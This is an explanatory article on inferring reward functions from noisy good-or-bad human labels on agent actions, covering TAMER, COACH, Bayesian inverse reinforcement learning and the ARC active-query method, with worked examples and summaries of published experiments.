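# Learning Reward Functions from Noisy Good-or-Bad Human Labels

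## Good-or-bad labels on actions and the mathematics used to read them

A person can teach an agent (a program or robot that acts step by step) what counts as success by watching it and labeling single actions as good or bad. An algorithm infers a reward function from these labels, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent trains on those numbers. Researchers have collected the labels through key presses, mouse clicks and, as in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals* (2019), recordings of brain activity. People mislabel some actions, so the algorithm has to infer a usable reward function even though some labels are wrong.

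In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) measured how accurately people label actions. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks, watched an agent cross a maze and pressed one key when a move was right and another when it was wrong. The agent made the right move with probability 0.8. It moved every 1.5 seconds in the slowest version and every 0.5 seconds in the fastest, and the researchers gathered 281 responses. At the slowest pace, workers correctly labelled 56.6% of the right moves and 41.5% of the wrong ones. These figures rose to 74.1% and 53.4% after the researchers dropped 22 people who had labelled fewer than half the moves. At the fastest pace, after the same filter, workers correctly labelled 56.4% of the right moves and 21.6% of the wrong ones.

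These percentages probably combine wrong key presses with missed ones, since a worker who pressed nothing in time also failed to label the move correctly. The difference matters because most of the agent's moves were right. If 80 of 100 moves at the slowest pace were right and every failure was a wrong key press, the workers would have marked about 21 right moves and only 11 wrong moves as wrong, so two out of three "wrong" marks would be false. If every failure was a missed press, no "wrong" marks would be false. At this pace, 40% of the workers said they had marked every move correctly, so their own reports are not a reliable guide to which kind of failure occurred.

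### Why judge moves instead of demonstrating them

Anyone who can solve the maze could steer the agent through it, so the argument for labels depends on tasks that people judge better than they perform. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) gives the example of a manoeuvre with so many joints and obstacles that a person may be unable to demonstrate it in full. The same person can still tell whether it succeeded, because judging requires only an understanding of the goal.

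*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended an earlier framework called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a trainer scores the agent's behaviour in real time and the agent picks the action it predicts will score highest. Nine people each played two games of Atari Bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained an agent for fifteen. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. On average, the agents also did better than an earlier method that learned from human demonstrations, which Warnell and colleagues attributed to Bowling being hard to play and easy to criticize.

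Nine trainers and one game provide limited evidence, and the trainers gave numerical scores, which carry more information than good-or-bad labels. Bowling is also easier to judge than a single step in a maze, because the trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell before giving feedback, while someone labeling a maze step has to look ahead.

In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) limited feedback to good or bad, reasoning that people find this easier than choosing a number, and let trainers answer "cannot tell" when unsure. Their agent averaged about 180 points in Bowling, against about 150 for a human expert, but it learned from the game's own score as well as the labels, so the result can't be attributed to the labels alone. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey of the field, concludes from results like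 Warnell's that a trainer's skill at the task need not limit the agent's performance, though the trainer's skill at giving feedback may still affect it.

### The maze as a decision process

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by collecting rewards, describes a task like the maze as a Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- The state s is the current situation, here the square on which the agent stands. The maze that Xu and colleagues used was a 10-by-10 grid, so it had at most 100 states.
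- The action a is what the agent does next, here a move in one of four directions. A label attaches to a state-action pair (s, a), that is, to one move from one square.
- The transition rule P(s′|s, a) gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In an ordinary maze each move has one certain result. On a slippery floor the probability would spread over several squares.
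- The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent earns for taking a in s. In this maze the only reward comes at the end, for winning or losing.
- The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ to the power t times its face value.

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.

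A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward to expect from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. Suppose the move onto the target earns 1, every other move earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From a square three moves away, a step towards the target has a Q-value of 0.9² = 0.81, because the reward arrives two moves later. A step in the opposite direction wastes two moves, so its Q-value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. An attentive observer would label the step towards the target good and the step away bad. These labels record which action is better but not by how much, so an algorithm must reconstruct the size of the difference to recover the Q-values.

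### Soft values and temperature

People sometimes make mistakes, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value is a poor model of a person. A common fix uses the maximum-entropy principle. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For the actions in one state, it is H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what is known, because a narrower one would add assumptions that the data do not support.

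In decision processes the principle enters as a bonus for randomness. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, add α H(π) to the reward in every state that the agent visits, where the temperature α sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. To see what follows, take a single state and look for the probabilities that maximize

Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) + α H(π),

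subject to their adding up to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives log π(a|s) = Q(s, a)/α plus a constant. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one is −V(s)/α, where

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α), summed over the actions.

This V(s) is the soft value, a smoothed version of the best Q-value in the state, and it is also the highest total that the expression above can reach. Putting it back in gives the soft-optimal policy:

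π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α).

Better actions are likelier, and no action is ever certain or impossible. What remains is to connect one state with the next, which the soft Bellman equation does:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

E is an average over the states s′ that the action may lead to. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state, averaged in this way. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the highest Q-value in s′ instead of V(s′). As α approaches zero, the soft value approaches that maximum, and the two equations agree. At higher temperatures, the Q-values include the agent's future randomness bonuses as well as its rewards.

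Suppose three actions in some state have Q-values of 1, 1 and 0. At temperature α = 1, the exponentials are 2.72, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 6.44, gives probabilities of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so the agent takes the bad action, the one with Q-value 0, about one time in six. At α = 0.1, the exponents are 10, 10 and 0, and the probability of the bad action falls to about one in 44,000. The two good actions split the remaining probability evenly, so neither can exceed one half at any temperature.

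The best Q-value in this state is 1, while the soft value is 1.86 at temperature α = 1 and 1.07 at α = 0.1. If an action in the previous state always leads here and earns no reward itself, then with γ = 0.9 its Q-value is 1.68 at α = 1 and 0.96 at α = 0.1. The ordinary equation would give 0.9.

Many papers use the inverse of the temperature, β = 1/α, and call it the rationality coefficient. Others fix α at 1 so that it drops out of the formulas. This loses no generality as long as the rewards can take any scale, because only the ratio of Q to α affects the policy.

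### From behaviour back to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the process described so far, in which behaviour follows from a given reward. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Assuming optimality is a problem when the behaviour is human. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues therefore brought the maximum-entropy principle into IRL in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), working with records of real driving and navigation that they called inherently noisy and imperfect.

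The statistical tool here is likelihood, the probability of the observed data under a candidate explanation. Suppose a person faces the same three actions four times and chooses the first, the second, the first again and then the third. One candidate has Q-values of (1, 1, 0), and another has (0, 1, 1). At α = 1, the probability of this record is 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.16, or about 0.012, under the first candidate and about 0.004 under the second. The maximum-likelihood method selects the candidate that makes the record most probable, here (1, 1, 0), under which the last choice is a slip. A model without randomness would rule out that candidate, because a perfect agent with those Q-values would never take the third action. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about demonstrations in general. They note that with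 the entropy bonus, every record of behaviour has some probability, even when no interesting reward makes all of it optimal.

Gleave and Toyer also show how the maximum-entropy principle and maximum likelihood are related. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features of each state-action pair, such as whether the move hits a wall, and look for the policy with the highest entropy among those whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's. The solution is the soft-optimal policy, and the multipliers that enforce the match are the reward weights. Choosing the weights that maximize the likelihood of the demonstrator's actions gives the same answer.

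A reward can be useful even when the aim is only to copy someone. Behavioural cloning skips the reward and fits a policy directly, by making the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) explains that a small error then takes the agent into states the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy, and the errors compound. A reward can also remain correct after a change that breaks a policy. If someone moves a wall in the maze, a stored list of one move per square may send the agent into it, but the reward for reaching the target is still correct, and the agent can use it to plan a new route. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

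A learned Q-function contains both things. The soft-optimal formula turns it into a policy, and Garg and colleagues rearrange the soft Bellman equation to read off a reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

This step needs the transition rule, or at least samples of what happens after each action, because the formula involves the next state. A drawback of inferring a reward is that the behaviour rarely determines it uniquely. Gleave and Toyer point out that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, and some of them would lead to different behaviour in states that the demonstrations never reached.

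### What a label might mean

Unlike a demonstration, which records a person's own choice, a label records a person's opinion of a choice the agent made. The mathematics so far does not show how to get a Q-value or a reward from that opinion.

Results can depend on both what the feedback represents and which algorithm learns from it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compared three algorithms in a 10-by-10 grid, using feedback that represented a reward, a policy or an advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average in that state. Q-learning and E-COACH learned well from all three types. TAMER struggled with rewards and advantages, although the paper notes that it handled advantages well in other experiments. Rewards are a problem because TAMER takes the action with the highest predicted feedback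 and looks no further ahead, so a reward that appears only at the target of a maze gives it no direction anywhere else.

Researchers have interpreted the good-or-bad label in three ways. The first treats it as a number, positive for good and negative for bad, and has the agent maximize the total. The second treats it as evidence about what a nearly optimal agent would choose, and assumes that the person labels an action good with probability π(a|s), the probability that the soft-optimal policy gives that action. The third assumes that each action has a correct label and that the person gives the opposite one with probability ε, called the flip rate.

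## The label as a reward or an advantage

Treating labels as numbers, say +1 for good and −1 for bad, requires no assumption about how people choose them. It is harder to decide how the agent should use the numbers, because adding them up like rewards can stop it from finishing its task.

### Why an agent that adds up labels may never arrive

Suppose a trainer's labels average +1 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step back, the task ends at the goal, and γ is 0.9. From two squares away, walking straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Pacing back and forth earns 1, then −0.5, then 1 again, without end:

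1 − 0.5(0.9) + 0.9² − 0.5(0.9³) + … = (1 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.81) = 0.55/0.19, or about 2.9.

One square from the goal, taking the last step is worth 1, while turning back is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 2.9, or about 2.1. A planner that maximizes summed labels therefore always turns back and never reaches the goal.

An average of −0.5 can easily come from human error. If a trainer marks every step forward as good but also marks one in four steps back as good, the steps back average 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) = −0.5. The average is the same if the trainer marks half the steps back as bad and leaves the rest unlabeled. With perfect labels, pacing would be worth only about 0.5, and the planner would walk to the goal. Pacing becomes worth more than walking to the goal once the trainer marks about 15% of the steps back as good. Errors that are equally common on good and bad steps don't create a loop as long as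 fewer than half the labels are wrong, because they shrink both averages by the same factor.

The labels from the fastest version of Xu and colleagues' maze study would also create a loop. Even if every failure was a missed key press, the labels would average about +0.56 for right moves and −0.22 for wrong ones, so a planner using them in this example would move back and forth.

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this the "positive circuits" problem. They traced it to trainers' observed tendency to give more positive than negative reward, and found that the problem arises when the agent gives later rewards nearly full weight. In the example above, the agent no longer gains by looping once γ falls below about 0.82. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), they reported that this positive bias causes problems even in tasks with no end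 point.

People don't seem to intend their labels as rewards for the learner to add up. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had people train a virtual animal, either by judging isolated actions or by giving feedback while it learned. A model in which feedback is a comment on the action fit the feedback in both experiments better than one in which the teacher expects the learner to maximize reward.

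### TAMER and the case for not looking ahead

If a label is a judgment of an action, the agent can use it without planning. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built TAMER on this argument. An agent rewarded at the end of a maze has to work out which of its many earlier moves deserved the reward. An attentive trainer has already considered where a move leads and judges it within a second or so. The agent then only has to predict that judgment, which is an ordinary supervised learning problem.

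TAMER fits a function Ĥ(s, a) to predict the labels. In the example, the agent compares predictions of +1 and −0.5 at each square, picks the higher and reaches the goal in two steps. Only the order of the predictions matters, so a trainer who is too generous with every action doesn't change the agent's choices. TAMER chooses the wrong moves when people mark bad moves good more often than they mark good moves good. If all their failures were wrong key presses, the fastest maze workers did this.

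Predicting the label is harder when the agent acts faster than people can respond. TAMER then divides the credit for each label among recent actions, using an assumed probability distribution for the trainer's delay. Each action's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to something that happened during that action. Knox and Stone tested this in Mountain Car, a task in which a car rocks back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a label arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. TAMER averages its predictions for these actions, weighted by credit, and corrects the model by a fraction of the difference between that average and the label.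 It doesn't update the model when no label arrives, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped giving labels.

In two experiments with TAMER, human labels sped up early learning but did not raise the best performance eventually reached. Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents and nine trained agents to play Tetris, pressing one key for positive feedback and another for negative. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The closest comparable method cleared 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Methods that searched directly for a good policy eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games. In Mountain Car, TAMER outperformed a conventional learning algorithm for the first five episodes, after which a version of that algorithm tuned for longer training caught up.

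The original TAMER used a linear model, which proved too simple to learn Atari Bowling from images of the screen. Deep TAMER replaced it with a neural network and stored each label so that the network could learn from it repeatedly. The network is trained to minimize the squared difference between Ĥ(s, a) and the label, weighted by the probability that the label refers to that action. A 15-minute session typically produced about 1,000 labels, and the agents passed their trainers' average score after seven minutes. Warnell and colleagues got better results when they allowed for delays of up to four seconds than when they assumed mostly shorter ones, probably because trainers gave feedback two to four seconds after the throw.

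Because the trainer does all the looking ahead, a TAMER agent cannot tell that a well-labelled move leads nowhere. If someone moves a wall in the maze, its predicted labels still favour the old route. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes VI-TAMER, a variant that restores planning by summing the predicted labels with a discount close to 1, which are the conditions under which the loop appears.

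A safer conversion treats the average labels as Q-values and uses the ordinary Bellman equation to calculate rewards from them. A step towards the goal has a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, the last step 1, and a step back −0.5 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.4. A planner given these rewards reaches the goal. However, the −1.4 depends partly on how often the trainer made mistakes, and the reward of 0.1 is for progress along the route that was best when the trainer gave the labels.

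### Labels that change as the agent improves

TAMER treats the trainer's judgement of an action as fixed, apart from noise. Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent gets better. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this on Mechanical Turk in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and rated each step on a slider from −50, a severe punishment, to +50, a generous reward. The researchers told them that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and showed them examples of each.

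In the first two rounds, depending on the participant's group, the dog followed a script in which it walked through the green squares (bad), took a detour round them (alright) or took the shortest permitted path (good). In the third round every dog took the detour, so all participants judged the same first step from the same square. If people judge an action without regard to the dog's earlier behaviour, the three groups should have given similar ratings.

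| The dog's first two rounds | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, and the other groups tended to punish it. The first group differed from each of the others at p < 0.01. The evidence that its average was above zero was weaker (p < 0.05 on a one-sided test). MacGlashan and colleagues do not report the number of participants.

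Some labels that look like mistakes when fitting a fixed reward may therefore reflect changes in the trainer's standard. A label from early in training can contradict a later one on the same state-action pair without either being a mistake.

The researchers concluded that feedback resembles an advantage, which compares an action with the agent's current behaviour. Their data only partly support this. A step that continues the dog's usual behaviour should have an advantage near zero, yet participants in the "alright" group rated it clearly negative. Participants who saw the dog decline from good behaviour should have given the harshest ratings, but they did not, although the difference between their ratings and the "alright" group's was not statistically significant. People seem to have judged the dog partly against its past behaviour and partly against the best route.

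### COACH and the policy gradient

For an agent with policy π, the advantage is

A(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Σ π(b|s) Qπ(s, b), summed over the actions b.

Here Qπ(s, a) is the total discounted reward from taking a and then continuing with the current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues show why the advantage of an action can change sign. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle action's advantage is about +0.5 while the agent nearly always takes the worst action, and about −0.5 once it nearly always takes the best one. A trainer who labels actions by their advantage would praise the middle action at first and later criticize it.

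Reinforcement learning already has a use for advantages. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change a policy's adjustable parameters, θ, so that total expected reward rises fastest. It equals the average of A(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s) over the states and actions the agent encounters, where ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in θ that most increases the log-probability of the action taken. MacGlashan and colleagues put the human label f in place of the advantage and called the result COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Its update is

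θ ← θ + η f ∇ log π(a|s),

where η is a small step size. A good label makes the action likelier, a bad label makes it less likely, and no label changes nothing. Take a maze square where the four moves start at 25% each, with one parameter per move, a temperature of 1 and η = 0.5. One good label raises the chosen move to about 35%, and one bad label lowers it to about 17%.

If the labels equal the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. To give such labels, the trainer would have to know the agent's policy, but in practice the trainer can only estimate it by watching. A good-or-bad label also gives at most the sign of the advantage. But adding the same amount to the label of every action in a state doesn't change the average update, as long as the agent samples its actions from its policy. The bias toward positive labels that traps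 a planner therefore does not harm COACH on average.

In the loop example, each label affects only the action it follows. Steps forward become more likely, steps back become less likely, and the agent learns to reach the goal. If the labels are true advantages, pacing also yields no net gain, because the advantages in any state average to zero over the agent's own choices.

This protection weakens when COACH uses an eligibility trace to spread labels over past actions. The trace is a running sum of the ∇ log π terms in which older terms are multiplied by λ at each step, so an action also gets discounted credit for later labels. If λ is 0.9 and the labels stay at +1 and −0.5 whatever the agent does, COACH optimizes nearly the same discounted total as the planner, and pacing once again scores higher than arriving. Avoiding this requires either a short trace or a trainer who stops praising what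 the agent already does.

COACH learns a policy but not a reward function. The labels change the action probabilities directly, and the algorithm never estimates what the trainer wants in a form that could be used for planning. If a wall in the environment moves, the agent therefore can't plan a new route from what it has learned, and the trainer has to start labeling again.

### Tests in simulation, on a robot and in Minecraft

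MacGlashan and colleagues compared the algorithms in an 8-by-5 grid with simulated trainers, running each algorithm 99 times with each trainer. When the trainer gave +1 for every optimal move and a larger reward at the goal, Q-learning performed poorly because it avoided finishing the task. TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When the labels were exact advantages, COACH did best, while 29% of the TAMER runs failed to improve in 100 episodes. Each method did well with the labels it was designed for. However, a human trainer could not supply exact advantages without seeing inside the agent. When reward came only from the task, COACH learned poorly without a trace and reasonably well with λ = 0.9. Shortening the trace to prevent loops therefore makes it harder to learn from delayed feedback.

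They then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to give +1, +4 or −1. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned three simple ones, such as following a ball, but failed at two that the trainer built up from parts. In one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave +4 to strengthen everything it had done on the way, but TAMER could not credit actions that far back.

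TAMER also forgot learned behavior. After many rapid rewards had taught the robot to stay still near the ball, one more reward made it drive off, because TAMER had come to predict more than a single reward. This failure depends on praise varying in strength. If every label is +1 or −1 and the model keeps a separate prediction for each state-action pair, a good label cannot lower the prediction. The trainer was also one of the paper's authors and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, which suits COACH.

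In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) gave COACH a neural network and used only good and bad labels. Two of the authors trained agents in Minecraft, which they slowed down to allow for human reaction times. The agents learned to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room from images alone, in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 labels. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it needed many labels before its behaviour changed, and on patrol it sometimes got stuck turning back and forth.

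Deep COACH reuses old labels, which is a problem if a label depends on the agent's policy at the time it was given. To correct for how often the agent now takes an action, it multiplies each stored update by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. But a positive label given for an improvement over poor behaviour still counts as positive after the agent has learned something better. The number of labels fell as the agents improved, as the advantage reading predicts, but the trainers had designed the algorithm, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how other people would label. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with non-expert trainers to future work.

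Researchers have continued to use both approaches. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which studies tone of voice as feedback, uses a TAMER agent with the discount set to zero and credit spread over recent actions, much like the 2009 version. CANDERE-COACH adapts COACH to work when some labels are wrong.

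## The label as the choice of a nearly optimal agent

A trainer's label can also be evidence about what a nearly optimal agent would do. The learner then looks for a reward function that makes both the good and the bad labels probable. Unlike TAMER and COACH, this approach gives the agent a reward function to plan with.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The mathematics comes from work on demonstrations. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) assumes that an expert tries to maximize total reward and that the expert's policy doesn't change over time, so each demonstrated action counts as separate evidence. The expert chooses actions by the soft-optimal formula, with probability π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). The Q-values are slightly different, because they come from the ordinary Bellman equation, which assumes that the expert makes no further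 mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir describe 1/α, the inverse of the temperature, as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

Bayes' rule then gives each candidate reward function R a posterior probability, which is its probability given the demonstrations. The posterior is proportional to the prior probability of R multiplied by the product of π(a|s) over all demonstrated state-action pairs. Ramachandran and Amir keep the whole distribution because several different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In their example, an expert keeps returning to a state where the best action leads back there with probability 0.4 and to each of two other states with probability 0.3. A high reward in any of the three states would explain this behaviour.

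The prior can encode knowledge about the task. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a bell-shaped prior centred on zero is suitable. For a task with a few goals, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior with peaks at the low and high ends of the reward range.

An agent still needs a single policy, and they prove that it should plan with the average of the reward functions in the posterior. The expected total reward of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in each state, so the policy that is best for the average reward function also has the highest average value across the candidates.

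"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method on randomly generated tasks with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of imperfect expert. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards and the policy more accurately than Ng and Russell's original algorithm.

### Adding bad labels

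Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, extended the method from demonstrations to labels. They assume that the person has instructions to label optimal actions good and all others bad, and sometimes makes mistakes. Their label model, the softmax likelihood, is

P(good | s, a) = π(a|s),
P(bad | s, a) = 1 − π(a|s).

Multiplying over all the labelled pairs gives the posterior:

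P(R | labels) ∝ P(R) × Π π(a|s) × Π (1 − π(a|s)),

where the first product runs over the good labels and the second over the bad ones. A method that learns from brain signals uses the same two probabilities.

The candidates from the earlier example have Q-values of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If α = 1 and a trainer marks the first action good and the third bad, the probability of these labels is 0.42 × 0.84, or about 0.36, under (1, 1, 0) and 0.16 × 0.58, or about 0.09, under (0, 1, 1). If both candidates were equally likely beforehand, (1, 1, 0) now has a probability of about 0.80. The good label alone would have raised it to 0.73, and the bad label alone to 0.59. Bad labels are usually less informative because most states have more wrong actions than right ones, so ruling out one action leaves several others.

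The term exp(V(s)/α), which makes the probabilities in a state add up to one, depends on the Q-values and so changes with the reward. Ramachandran and Amir nevertheless treat it as a constant that cancels when they compare two candidate rewards. It cannot be ignored when some labels are bad, because 1 − π(a|s) is only meaningful if π(a|s) is a true probability.

### How far one label moves the Q-values

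The derivatives of the log-likelihood show how each label changes the estimates. For a good label, the quantity to differentiate is log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α. A small increase in Q(s, b) raises V(s) by π(b|s) times as much. The derivative is therefore

(1 − π(a|s))/α for the labelled action, and
−π(b|s)/α for any other action b.

For a bad label, the quantity is log(1 − π(a|s)). The derivative of π(a|s) with respect to Q(s, a) is π(a|s)(1 − π(a|s))/α. Dividing this by 1 − π(a|s) and changing the sign gives

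−π(a|s)/α for the labelled action.

The other actions share an increase of π(a|s)/α in proportion to their own probabilities. In a state with Q-values of (1, 1, 0) and α = 1, the derivatives are:

| Label | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good on action 1 | +0.58 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| Bad on action 1 | −0.42 | +0.31 | +0.11 |
| Good on action 3 | −0.42 | −0.42 | +0.84 |
| Bad on action 3 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

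A bad label on the third action agrees with the current estimate and changes little, while a good label has about five times the effect. COACH responds to a bad label by reversing the update it would make for a good one, so criticizing an action the agent rarely takes has a large effect in COACH and almost none here.

A label can change its own Q-value by at most 1/α per unit of step size, where α is the temperature. Cui and Niekum used a temperature of 0.005 in their main experiments, which makes this limit 200. A single wrong label can therefore outweigh many correct ones that agree with the current estimate.

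To change the reward itself, the learner has to know how each Q-value depends on it. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) derives this for demonstrations when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to a feature's weight is the expected discounted total of that feature when the agent takes a in s and then acts optimally, except at points where changing the weight changes which policy is optimal. For labels, the chain rule uses the difference between this total for the labelled action and its average over the other actions, weighted by their probabilities. The derivative of the label's log-likelihood is that difference multiplied by (1 − π(a|s))/α for a good label and by −π(a|s)/α for a bad one.

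In the maze, suppose the only feature is reaching the target, with a weight of 1. From three squares away, the discounted total is 0.81 for a step towards the target and 0.66 for a step away. If these are the only two moves and α is 0.1, the agent steps towards the target with probability 0.82. For that step, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the weight is +0.27 for a good label and −1.27 for a mistaken bad label. One mistake therefore cancels nearly five correct labels at this weight.

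### How ARC chooses what to show

Instead of following these derivatives to a single best reward, Cui and Niekum sample many rewards from the posterior. Their method, Active Reward learning from Critiques (ARC), uses the samples to decide what behaviour a person should judge next. Earlier active methods picked separate states and asked for the best action in each, which can be hard to decide out of context. ARC shows a sequence of moves, called a trajectory, and repeats four steps:

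1. The person marks the points where the trajectory turns from good to bad or back again, and labels each segment. Every state-action pair in a segment gets the segment's label.
2. The algorithm draws reward functions from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a form of guided random search. It changes the current reward function slightly, solves the task again to get new Q-values, and calculates the new posterior probability. If the new reward is more probable, the search moves there. If it is half as probable, the search moves there half the time. Cui and Niekum keep every 20th sample, because consecutive samples are very similar.
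3. For each state-action pair that it might show, the algorithm estimates how much a label would change the distribution over rewards.
4. The algorithm shows the person the candidate trajectory with the largest expected change.

The third step measures change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If B is the current belief, B₊ the belief after a good label and B₋ the belief after a bad one, the expected information gain is

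G(s, a) = P(good) D(B₊‖B) + P(bad) D(B₋‖B).

The weights matter because a surprising label would change the belief greatly but is unlikely. If the two candidates (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are equally likely and α = 1, labeling the second action has an expected gain of zero, because a good label has the same probability under both candidates. Labeling the first or third action has an expected gain of about 0.045, so ARC would select one of those.

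ARC takes reward functions from its samples, works out the optimal policy for each, and uses the trajectories these policies produce as candidates. Finding the best trajectory exactly would take too long, since four available moves give 65,536 sequences of eight moves from a single starting square. Building a trajectory one informative move at a time is faster, but the agent could end up pacing back and forth, which a person would find hard to judge. For each candidate, ARC adds up the expected gains along the trajectory, counting each step 0.9 times as much as the one before, because later estimates assume the person has given the expected labels so far.

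### Results with a simulated trainer

Cui and Niekum first illustrated the information measure in a 5-by-5 grid in which every square had one of five features. After two demonstrations, the algorithm asked about one action at a time. Over four queries, the policy loss, which measures how far the learned policy falls short of the optimal one, fell from 60% to 32%, 28%, 24% and 0%. These are all multiples of 4%, so they are probably the share of the 25 squares where the policy chose a wrong move. The last query removed all the remaining policy loss but reduced the entropy of the reward distribution by less than 1%, so an agent can learn the right behaviour while still being uncertain about the reward.

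The main tests used 8-by-8 grids with randomly assigned features and random weights. The researchers created 100 grids for each of four levels of complexity, from 8 to 48 features, and a program that knew the optimal policy gave the labels. They compared ARC with two alternatives:

- Random showed the trainer trajectories without trying to choose informative ones.
- Active sampling, an earlier method, picked the states where it was least certain what to do and asked for a demonstration in each. It asked for as many demonstrations per round as ARC's trajectory had moves.

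Active sampling should have an advantage per round, because a demonstration identifies a right action while a bad label only rules one out. After four rounds, ARC's policy loss was about midway between Random's and active sampling's. After twelve, it was very close to active sampling's, and lower in the grids with fewer features. In the grids with 48 features, ARC did much better than Random and slowly caught up with active sampling.

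ARC did best of the three when Cui and Niekum compared policy loss with the trainer's effort. Trajectories of eight moves needed two division points on average, and they counted placing each point as the same effort as giving one demonstration. This favours ARC, because a person has to watch and judge all eight moves to know where the divisions belong, while the simulated trainer knew immediately.

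In a second simulated task, a robot learned where to place an object relative to two others on a table. ARC overtook both alternatives after about five rounds. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) later directed questions at states where the learned reward might generalize badly. It reported better results than standard active methods in gridworlds, simulated driving and table setting.

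The main experiments used perfect labels, but Cui and Niekum also tested ARC with 10%, 20% and 40% noise. At 40%, they could improve its performance by raising the temperature above 0.01, which reduces the influence of labels that contradict the current estimate. They left tests with human trainers to future work. The method is slow because estimating the gain from one state-action pair takes two sampling runs, and every step of a run requires solving the task again.

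### When two actions are equally good

Some states in the placement task had several equally good moves. A demonstration shows only one of them, while ARC can collect good labels on all of them, which Cui and Niekum count as an advantage. However, the softmax likelihood uses π(a|s) as the probability of a good label. These probabilities add up to one in each state, so raising one means lowering others. Under this likelihood, if a person labelled every action in a state once, the expected number of good labels would be exactly one.

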